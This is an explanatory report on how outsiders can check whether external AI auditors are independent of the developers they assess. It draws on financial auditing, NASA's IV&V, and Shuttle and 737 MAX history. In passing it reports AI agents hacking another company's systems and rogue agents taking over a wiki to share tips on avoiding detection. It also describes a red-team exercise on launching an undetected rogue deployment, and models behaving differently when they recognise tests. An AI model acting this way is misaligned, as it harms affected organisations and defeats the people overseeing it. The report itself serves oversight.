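# Verifying the independence of external AI auditors from the developers they assess

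## What an external AI audit is and what independence means

In an external AI audit, an outside organisation examines an AI company's models or how the company manages their risks. The company that builds the models is the developer, and the outside organisation is the external auditor, which many writers call an evaluator or assessor. An engagement is a single agreed piece of audit work, with terms on scope, access, payment and publication. Developers usually negotiate those terms and can end the engagement, so anyone who wants to rely on the result has to ask how independent the auditor is.

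Customers, insurers and others outside an AI developer want audits because trying a public product tells them little about how the developer trained it or what its internal tests found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding. The paper defines evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Assessment covers either or both. The paper reserves "audit" for a demanding kind of third-party assessment based on deep, secure access to non-public information.

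Much of what the press calls an audit falls short of that, because most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to the same paper. The question of independence arises in both cases, and this report uses "external auditor" for both. Some of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in the field's growth.

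### Who does the assessing

Developers assess their own models first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a redacted risk report in August 2026, for example. Nobody has better access than the developer's own staff, but they work for a company that gains from releasing the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded in an essay that although the company's risk reports and model cards (documents that describe a model's behaviour and risks) run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

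An outside organisation can do the work under an agreement with the developer. In 2026 METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, produced a report on what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic cooperated with it. One tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to Wiblin, a podcast host who covered the report, the tester had to imagine that he was an evil version of Claude and work out how to launch a "rogue AI deployment", a copy of the model running outside the company's control, without getting caught. No outsider could run such an exercise without the developer's consent. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

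Governments also run institutes that test models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they found safety problems which the developers then fixed. A government institute does not rely on the developer for funding, but it may still need the developer's goodwill to get access, because a public body does not necessarily have legal powers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described the US process in September 2026 as voluntary.

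Assessors also differ in what they do with their access. Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR and the UK institute generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Buck also distinguishes reports that state the facts behind their conclusions from reports that, in effect, offer only the auditor's assurance that private facts look fine. Readers of the second kind cannot redo the reasoning and must rely on the auditor's judgement, so a doubt about the auditor's independence becomes a doubt about the whole conclusion.

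### Independence in fact and in appearance

The terms "independent in fact" and "independent in appearance" come from financial auditing, which has the longest experience with auditor independence. An AI auditor is independent in fact when the developer's interests do not influence its judgement, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no reason to think they do.

In 2000, the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, adopted a rule requiring company auditors to be independent in both mind and appearance. The rule treats independence of mind as a state of objectivity and lack of bias. There is rarely direct evidence of this, such as an email in which an audit manager tells a colleague to drop a finding because the client will object. The SEC recognized that people can generally judge a state of mind only from external facts, so an auditor also fails the rule if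 a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The international code of ethics for accountants also requires both. *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, explains that independence of mind is "not enough" and that an impartial observer must also see the auditor as independent.

Outsiders can directly inspect only the appearance of independence. A journalist can read a contract or trace a job move, but cannot see whether a tester chose a milder word with next year's access in mind. Neither the presence nor the absence of visible ties proves whether anyone skewed a finding.

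The SEC staff explained that the rule judges appearance by an objective standard, the reasonable investor, so that it does not become a matter of taste or reputation. Securities law already used this standard elsewhere. Under a test of this kind, an undisclosed tie counts against an auditor even if nobody has noticed it yet, but loose suspicion does not.

In 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi's article contains no evidence that the marriage affected the findings, so it makes no case against METR's independence in fact. An informed outsider could still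 ask about the marriage, and the timing of Christiano's appointment is a relevant but partial answer. Critics also object to METR staff's links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk. That is a separate issue because those links are to a movement rather than to the developer being assessed.

IFAC lists five threats to an auditor's independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. They apply readily to AI audits. An auditor may want the next contract (self-interest), may have helped design the safeguards it now tests (self-review), or may have publicly supported the developer (advocacy). Its staff may have grown friendly with the people they assess (familiarity), or may fear losing access if they publish something harsh, even if the developer isn't paying for the audit (intimidation).

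Engineers who check safety-critical software sort the matter differently, by the arrangements that protect the checker:

- Technical independence means that the auditor uses its own people, methods and tools to decide what to test and how.
- Managerial independence means that the auditor answers to someone other than the developer's management and sets its own scope and schedule.
- Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the auditor's budget.

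All three concern external facts, which makes them usable by someone who cannot read minds.

### Four grades of evidence

Some claims by auditors and developers about independence are much better supported than others. The four-grade scale below is this reference's own, not a published standard. The right-hand column illustrates each grade with the same claim, that an auditor takes no payment from the developer.

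| Grade | What supports the claim | Example: "we take no payment from the developer" |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | One party says so | The auditor says so on its website |
| Matched | Both parties say so in separate statements | The developer also states, in its own document, that it pays the auditor nothing |
| Documented | A record that outsiders can read | The published contract contains no fee, and the auditor's accounts list its income by source |
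| Inspected | A body with legal powers has examined the matter | A regulator demands the payment records of both organisations and compares them |

For example, Curi reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models. Based on that report alone, the claim is "declared". It would become "matched" if the developers separately said the same, and would reach a higher level only if someone produced records.

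Moving from declared to matched adds less assurance than it appears to, because both parties want the audit to seem independent. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between rivals would be, and is mainly useful for exposing contradictions. Moving to documented adds more assurance, particularly if the record was made for some other purpose and a false entry would have had consequences. The exact wording of the record still matters. A contract without a fee may still provide free computing time, and an organisation's accounts do not cover shares that an employee owns privately.

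A low grade is not evidence that a claim is false. An honest auditor may be unable to get a grade above "declared" if its contract is confidential. The grades also don't measure the quality of the audit. Brundage and colleagues have a separate scale for that, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest it can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

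### Why the question became pressing in September 2026

Until recently, external testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses the most severe risks, some of which may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it tests models as a business and is preparing to work inside developers, but events in the summer of 2026 strengthened it.

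In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. METR investigated this incident, and Apollo notes that it arose much too early in development for a final test to have caught it. Researchers then discovered an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about. According to *Anthropic CEO calls to slow the race toward AI ‘superintelligence’* (Nolan, 2026), rogue agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips on avoiding detection. The second discovery bears more directly on auditing because it showed that outsiders could not count on a developer to report its own incidents. In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

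On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first step was for every leading developer to admit embedded evaluators, employees of an external auditor who work inside the developer's offices or systems. They would have ongoing, "employee-like" access, and would verify that the developer keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank supervisor represents a public authority, whereas the evaluators in Amodei's first step would be there by the developer's own commitment.

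Nolan reports that Anthropic immediately committed to giving the evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, add that evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops.

Other leaders responded within hours. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counted four in favour of a slower pace by that evening: Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", in a post reproduced in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). In the remarks Berkowitz quotes, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay's general direction but did not mention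 evaluators. Berkowitz also doubted whether the companies agreed on what "embedded third-party evaluators" meant.

The doubt was reasonable. In November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot programme offered much more restricted access than Altman had promised. Embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by then, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed writing the arrangement into law.

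Embedding auditors in a developer lets them see more but can also make them more lenient. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, about the plan. Chiodo said that auditors need access to people above all, but he expected those with a desk and a badge to join the staff for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". IFAC calls this a familiarity threat, and it grows with the access that makes an audit useful. Both critics also distrusted Anthropic's plan to keep a redaction right, a contract term that lets the developer remove material from a report before publication. Amodei limited it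 to security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material and ruled out redacting a finding for being unfavourable. Readers who see only the redacted report cannot easily confirm that the developer kept to that limit.

Software engineers set conditions for independent checking long before these events, so their requirements come first. Next come the places where those requirements do not fit AI, and the rules others have since written for AI evaluators. The checks on an auditor then start with who chose it and who set its scope and access, because a developer that controls selection and scope can shape the result before anyone is paid or drafts a report. The remaining checks cover, in order, control of the budget, the auditor's freedom to report, and the jobs, shares and personal relationships of its staff.

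## What software assurance requires of an independent verification team

Engineers who build software for spacecraft, reactors and weapons often have a second team check the first team's work, a practice called independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification tests whether the software matches its specification, and validation tests whether it does what its users need in real conditions. A program can match its specification exactly and still fail validation.

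The main standard is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The current edition, IEEE 1012-2024 (IEEE, 2025), covers whole systems and hardware as well as software. The definitions of independence below come from an annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reactor safety systems, *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software*, endorses that edition with some exceptions. Anyone writing the definitions into a contract should check them against the 2024 text.

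IEEE labels the annex "informative", so it explains terms but sets no requirements. According to the annex, the strictest form of independence generally becomes compulsory through regulations and other standards imposed on a project. An outsider therefore learns little about an auditor's independence if the auditor claims only to "follow IEEE 1012".

### What each kind of independence demands

Technical independence requires that the people who check the software had no part in developing it. They must also form their own understanding of the problem and of how the software is meant to solve it. IEEE requires this because people too close to a solution overlook subtle errors in it.

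The verification team should also use or build its own testing tools. IEEE lets it share the developer's tools, such as a large simulator, where a second version would cost too much, but the team must first test any shared tool. Otherwise a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the software from both teams. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use do not need this testing.

Managerial independence requires that responsibility for the checking lie with an organisation separate from both the developers and the managers who run the project. That organisation chooses which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, when to do the work and which problems to pursue. It delivers its findings to the developers and the project's managers at the same time, so the developers cannot soften them first. The developers may not demand prior approval or apply pressure, "direct or indirect".

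An AI auditor needs more freedom than this, because both recipients are inside the project and the annex gives the checkers no right to report anything to the public or an authority.

Financial independence requires that the verification team's budget be outside the developer's control, whoever supplied the money. IEEE requires this so that nobody can divert the money before the team finishes its work or use it to influence the team. A developer could therefore meet the requirement by paying into a fund that somebody else manages, while an auditor paid by a third party could fail it if the developer can redirect the payments.

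### The five forms in the IEEE annex

IEEE describes five common ways that projects combine the three kinds of independence, and it grades each kind as rigorous, conditional or minimal.

| Form | Who checks the software | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation that answers to neither the developers nor their managers | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
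| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the prime integrator, the company managing the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not write the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
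| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the developers' reviews and check that they follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The grades are only approximate. IEEE's table rates the internal form as conditional on all three kinds of independence, but its text describes all three as compromised, because the development group controls the budget and peer pressure may weaken the checking. IEEE treats the modified form as fully independent financially because the integrator sets aside a separate budget, but *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from the National Academies Press, points out that the checkers and the developers both get their funding and direction from the same part of the integrator. An outsider should ask who can change the separate budget after it has been set aside.

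IEEE uses "embedded" for checkers employed by the developer, whereas the AI industry uses it for evaluators employed by an external auditor. IEEE also leaves the word "independent" out of its embedded form's name. The form in the IEEE table closest to the AI industry's embedded evaluator is "integrated", in which outsiders work beside the developers and give up some technical independence for faster feedback. But the integrated form also requires rigorous managerial and financial independence, so an embedded evaluator does not qualify if the developer sets the evaluator's tasks or can cut the evaluator's budget, regardless of who employs the evaluator.

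### The dispute over the Space Shuttle

NASA argued over most of these points in the years after the Challenger accident of 1986. In 1988 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, looked at how NASA checked the Shuttle's flight software. It found that IBM, which wrote the software, also did the "independent" checking, with some further checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center. The panel and a House of Representatives committee both called for real independence, and in May 1988 NASA hired the contractor Intermetrics to do the checking.

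By 1992 NASA had cut the Intermetrics contract from 40 people to 24, and the office that ran the Shuttle programme planned to end it that October. This would have saved $3.2 million a year from a flight software budget of well over $100 million. A new committee under the computer scientist Nancy Leveson considered the plan and published its conclusions in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993).

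The programme office conceded that the independent checks had been useful, but argued that the software and the developers' own checks had matured, so NASA might reduce risk more by spending the money elsewhere. It called those in-house checks "embedded" verification, a third use of the word, which the committee found very confusing.

The committee replied that Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted 37 error reports since 1988. Twelve concerned faults that could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew, and three more concerned equally serious faults in situations that NASA's procedures were supposed to rule out. The developers' own checks had missed several of the most serious faults. Four arose where IBM's main software interacted with Rockwell's backup software, and one of those could have shut down all the main engines. The committee explained that each developer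 had reason to examine only its own part. It also said that $3.2 million a year was cheap insurance, given that NASA had paid about $2 billion to replace Challenger.

IBM, Rockwell and one NASA centre objected that the evidence did not show that their own parts of the process were inadequate. The committee answered that it had judged the process as a whole, and NASA kept the independent checks. The error reports are good evidence that outsiders found faults the developers had missed, but they cannot show how many accidents this prevented. The committee accepted that nobody could measure the risk accurately.

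In its report's summary, the National Research Council committee concluded that the contractor, Intermetrics, had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. The Shuttle programme office supplied the budget, and a board within the programme decided which functions Intermetrics could investigate.

A near-failure in orbit suggested the risks of that control. In May 1992, the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour was trying to reach and repair a stranded satellite when the routine that calculated the approach failed to produce an answer. The routine stored the Shuttle's position and velocity to more digits than the limits it used, and this mismatch kept the calculation from converging. The crew nearly abandoned the rescue before engineers on the ground sent up a workaround.

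Intermetrics had already built a tool to look for this type of mismatch, and it found more than 3,400 places where the main software mixed the two levels of precision. To save money, the programme office then restricted the detailed analysis to functions it classed as critical to safety, which excluded the approach routine. The National Research Council judged that Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if the office had let it continue. The council was giving an opinion about something that never happened, but it based that opinion on a specific tool, a specific type of error and a dated decision to restrict the analysis.

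The same incident shows why validation matters. The requirements specified the faulty precision, so IBM's code matched its specification and passed every test before the flight. Checkers who only compared the code with the specification would have approved it too.

Intermetrics also supplied the compiler, the program that translated the flight software into machine instructions, so part of its job was to check software that its own product had processed. IFAC would call this a self-review threat. Intermetrics reported several errors in the compiler's library of standard functions, which counts in its favour, but nobody can tell from these reports whether it overlooked others.

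However, US Air Force representatives told the committee that findings take longer to reach developers when the checking team is further from their daily work. The committee called the Shuttle arrangement a compromise between independence and close teamwork, but still judged it valuable. It had found no case of peer pressure suppressing a concern, but thought the risk serious enough to justify outside checkers. It recommended giving responsibility for independent verification and validation (IV&V) to bodies separate from the Shuttle programme and from the NASA centres that developed and operated the Shuttle's software.

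The committee's definitions of the three kinds of independence closely match those in the IEEE annex. One reason may be that Roger Fujii, who chaired the working group for the 2004 standard, had sat on the committee. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for the definitions than if unconnected experts had written the two texts.

### How NASA's programme works now

NASA set up a permanent IV&V programme in 1993, which it attributes directly to the National Research Council's recommendations and the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. The programme has its own building in Fairmont, West Virginia. The Goddard Space Flight Center administers it, and the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance guides its work. This puts the checkers outside the reporting line of the projects they check, although they still work for the same agency.

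NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists the projects that must have IV&V. They include every human spaceflight project, every project that costs more than $1 billion over its life, and many cheaper ones with important payloads. The head of a mission directorate, the part of NASA that runs a group of missions, can add projects to the list but not remove them. Earlier versions of the rule gave this power to the agency's safety chief, who is further from the projects.

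According to NASA's *SWE-223*, a project on the list cannot exempt itself and must justify in writing any request for less checking. An advisory board reviews the request and makes a recommendation, and the agency's safety chief makes the final decision. The handbook's stated reason is that a project may underestimate its risks or cut the checking to save time and money.

A project also cannot choose a verifier for its leniency, because the Fairmont facility is the only provider unless NASA approves another. The provider must not belong to a company associated with the developer, and NASA forbids any "actual or perceived" conflict of interest between the two. Financial auditors use the same two tests, which they call independence in fact and independence in appearance.

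NASA funds independent verification and validation (IV&V) separately from each project's own budget, so a project manager who runs short cannot take money from it. But if the central budget cannot cover every project on the list, those left out must pay for IV&V themselves or obtain a waiver. A project that pays directly gains some of the influence that the central budget was meant to remove. The handbook still requires someone other than the developer to control the money, but an outsider would want to know who controls it in practice.

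The handbook states that the IV&V team decides for itself what to analyse, how and when, but it also tells the team to negotiate its work plan with the project. The team assesses the risks itself before it negotiates, and a representative of the safety office must agree to the plan, so the project can influence the scope but cannot set it alone.

NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the team's working procedure, adds further safeguards. The plan must describe the team's right of access to proprietary and classified information and how the team will secure it. Every finding must rest on evidence, and a colleague reviews each of the most serious findings before the team sends it to the project. The team tracks every issue until it is closed, which may mean accepting the risk. Shuttle managers accepted risks through "waivers", decisions to fly with a known error, and one 1992 mission flew with 50 of them.

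The findings go to the project's managers, engineers and software assurance staff. The project may inspect the team's plans and data and audit its methods, which guards against careless verification. These arrangements do not provide for a public report. NASA is the customer for most of this software and bears the risk, so it has its own reasons to want accurate findings.

A verification team needs to know which projects exist to make good use of its right to choose what to examine. An audit published by SpaceRef recommended that NASA regularly give the IV&V facility a complete and accurate list of the agency's programmes and projects, and NASA agreed.

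### More independence for greater harm

Full independence is expensive, and engineers do not demand it for all software. IEEE sorts software into four integrity levels by how bad an error could be and how likely it is that the conditions triggering it will occur. It associates the classical form with level 4, where an error could kill people or cause extensive social or financial loss, and considers the modified form appropriate for level 3.

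Two other standards set out the scale in more detail. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as the system that shuts down a chemical plant. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, adapts the approach to road vehicles. Both require a functional safety assessment, a formal judgement of whether the system is safe enough, and specify how independent the assessor must be. In the early and late stages of a project, IEC 61508 grades hazards by their consequences. While engineers build the system, it uses a related measure, the safety integrity level. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, which reflect how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether a driver could control it.

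| Standard | Grade of hazard | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Minor injury | A person not responsible for the work |
| IEC 61508 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | An independent person or an independent department, depending on the project |
| IEC 61508 | Several deaths | An independent department or an independent organisation, depending on the project |
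| IEC 61508 | Very many deaths | An independent organisation |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A | No requirement |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B | A different person from the one who did the work (assessment recommended, not required) |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL C | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

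In the two middle grades of IEC 61508, a more independent assessor is more suitable when the designers lack experience with similar systems, or when the design or technology is unusually complex or new. Otherwise, a less independent assessor is enough.

Neither standard requires an outside company, even at its highest level of independence. IEC 61508 allows a separate organisation within the same company if it has its own management and resources, and ISO 26262 requires only separation from the department that did the work. An external auditor is a separate legal entity from the AI developer, but that may not be enough for the top grade of ISO 26262, which depends on management, resources and authority over release. A contract can give the developer influence over the auditor's management and resources, and few external auditors have any authority over release.

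ISO 26262 requires someone with the highest degree of independence to review the hazard analysis, whatever grade the analysis produces. This is the one exception to the standard's sliding scale. The grade determines how much scrutiny everything else gets, so a team that could grade its own product as harmless could avoid most later checks.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

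The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design, but it has never had enough engineers to examine every detail, so it lets manufacturers' employees make some of the decisions on its behalf. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly. Under the system used for the 737 MAX, Boeing selected them, and they reported through a unit that Boeing ran. Boeing also paid their salaries, although their duty while doing this work was to the FAA.

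Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it a false reading. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and published its *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft in September 2020.

The committee drew on Boeing's 2016 survey of its own authorised representatives, carried out while the 737 MAX was going through certification. Among respondents, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey recorded perceptions and does not measure how often pressure changed a decision. The second figure is more worrying, because a representative who is afraid to report pressure leaves no record of it for the regulator to find.

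The committee also documented cases in which representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA. In 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Representatives at Boeing knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

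In IEEE's terms this was at best the internal form, whereas IEEE would look for the classical form for a product whose failure could kill hundreds of people. The representatives had legal authority and the expertise and access that outsiders lack, but their employer's interests did not match their duty. This was not the only cause of the crashes, since the committee also faulted Boeing's design assumptions and the FAA's own oversight. Congress nevertheless reformed the arrangement in December 2020, passing a law that gave the FAA approval over the individual representatives and made Boeing's supervisors liable to civil penalties for interfering with their work.

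### Questions for any auditor

The standards and the two cases lead to the following questions, listed roughly in the order an outsider would check an AI auditor. An accreditation body could ask them of auditors in general, and a customer or journalist could ask them about a single engagement. A few will need adapting, because AI models lack some things these standards rely on, such as a full specification.

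1. Who chose the auditor, and could the developer have picked a more lenient one?
2. Who judged how much harm the system could do, and is the auditor independent enough for harm on that scale?
3. Who decided what the auditor would examine, by what methods and when, and could the developer refuse?
4. Does the auditor have a complete list of the systems it might examine, and a written right of access to confidential material?
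5. Did the auditor use its own tools, or test the developer's tools before relying on them?
6. Who controls the budget, and can that party cut it or redirect it before the work is finished?
7. Who receives the findings, do they receive them as early as the developer does, and must anyone approve them first?
8. Who follows each finding until the developer fixes the problem or a named person accepts the risk?
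9. If the developer rejects a serious finding, is there a higher authority to which the auditor can take it?
10. Did anyone on the audit team help to build the system or its safeguards, and does the auditor sell the developer anything else?
11. Who pays and promotes the people doing the work, and can they report pressure without putting their jobs at risk?

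## Where the software assurance requirements do not fit AI models

The engineering standards are written for software that a customer ordered, that has a written specification, and that stays the same while a second team checks it. Little of this is true of AI models. Each mismatch weakens at least one of the three kinds of independence, so an outsider judging an AI auditor needs something else to check in place of that kind.

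### No customer who can refuse delivery

NASA commissions both its flight software and the team that verifies it, and can decline to fly the software. A frontier model usually has no such customer, because the developer builds it on its own initiative and the public starts using it only after release. The audit often involves only the developer and the auditor, and the developer decides whether its own product is acceptable.

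In October 2026 METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But Anthropic could have used its veto to keep a harsh review from anyone outside the company. The reviewers expect different terms for future work.

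METR's assessment of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had a milder version of the same problem. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text, which Anthropic printed in its system card (METR, 2026). Because the two organizations agreed on the text, a reader who finds the same words in METR (2026) and the system card cannot count them as two separate statements.

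The lack of a customer mainly weakens managerial independence, because the auditor answers only to the developer. It also weakens financial independence, because no second party holds a budget. An outsider should look for a substitute for the customer, someone outside the developer's management who receives the full findings and can refuse the developer something it wants. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the unredacted report to the developer's board and, in some cases, to regulators. They also want governments to require audits of the AI systems that governments buy. A board is the weakest of these substitutes, because it also benefits when the developer releases a model.

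Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes how businesses that use AI products sometimes hire their own evaluators, which restores the customer's role in commissioning the assessment. Such a business can refuse to buy the product, but it will rarely have enough leverage to make the developer show how it trained the underlying model.

### No specification to check against

Engineers who verify flight software compare it with written requirements. Nobody has written down what a general-purpose model should do with every request it might receive, so the auditor has to choose or invent the tests, and that choice largely determines the result.

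Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a client in the car industry that feared its AI system would distract drivers. No existing test covered this, so her company had to devise one. She added that "a hundred percent of the time" she helps clients define what "good" means. This is reasonable when the client wants a safe product for its own use, but it lets a developer hoping for a quick release help set its own pass mark.

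The choice of test also matters because an auditor whose tests are too easy to find a model's limits has to rely more on the developer. In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks (METR, 2026). It therefore also relied on the trend among earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic to conclude that the model could probably not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR was open about this.

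A developer that helps to choose the tests weakens the auditor's technical independence. An outsider should ask who chose the tests and the pass mark, whether they did so before seeing any results, and whether the model could realistically have failed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and register them in advance, as scientists do with clinical trials and other experiments. An outsider can then compare the dated registration with the final report.

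An auditor can treat a developer's published safety policies as a partial specification, but the developer wrote them and can make them easy to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before releasing a system. Confirming this would tell an auditor almost nothing. They therefore want auditors to apply laws and industry practice as well, although they concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet.

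### A product that changes and is hard to inspect

A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can read its code. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so a single run shows little. The developer may also update the model or the software around it, which, according to Brundage and colleagues, can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

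The auditor cannot read the model as an engineer reads code, and what it can learn depends on the access it receives. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to different possible words.
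- White-box access covers all of the internals and lets the auditor retrain the model for testing.

An auditor with less access is more likely to miss a model's dangerous abilities. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether humans could lose control of a model.

Auditors depend on the developer for information about whatever they cannot examine themselves. METR based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR supplemented this evidence with its own tests. Such an assessment can be competent and honest, but its technical independence is limited because the developer made most of the measurements.

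For managerial independence, IEEE wants the verification team to set its own schedule, but a developer with a release date usually sets the AI auditor's. METR had 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor needs time to repeat tests whose results vary and to investigate unexpected results.

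The report should name the exact model version, the test dates, the number of runs and the level of access, and say which changes would invalidate its findings. An outsider can check for these details without technical training. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access, meaning that evaluators can keep using the same version after the developer has replaced it. Stable access lets a second evaluator repeat the tests and prevents the developer from simply publishing its best run.

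Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can affect even a fully independent auditor's results. An outsider should therefore ask whether anyone has measured the size of this effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) urged Anthropic to do so.

### The developer's models as audit tools

Auditors can use one language model to grade the answers of another, a method called "LLM-as-judge". If the developer being assessed also built the judge, the two models may have the same blind spots. IEEE allows a verification team to share the developer's tools provided that the team tests them first. A judge model is hard to test because, like the model under audit, it has no full specification and its answers vary.

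Research on AI-written programs supports the worry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and checked whether the resulting programs failed the same tests. When they combined programs by majority vote, groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that fully independent failures would have allowed, and groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. The researchers studied programming rather than grading, so their figures do not show how often a judge would overlook its own developer's mistakes, but they do make it risky to assume that it wouldn't.

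The auditor also has to send its questions to a model that usually runs on the developer's computers. If the developer kept the questions, it could train its next model on them, which would spoil the test. Brundage and colleagues say that developers should promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent.

These dependencies weaken technical independence, and free use of the developer's models also weakens financial independence, because the developer can withdraw it. An outsider should ask which models the auditor used as tools and who paid for them. Ideally, the auditor uses judge models from several companies and has people recheck a sample of the grades. The auditor has to use the model it is assessing, so for that model the outsider should look for a written promise about the test questions.

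### A small pool of specialists

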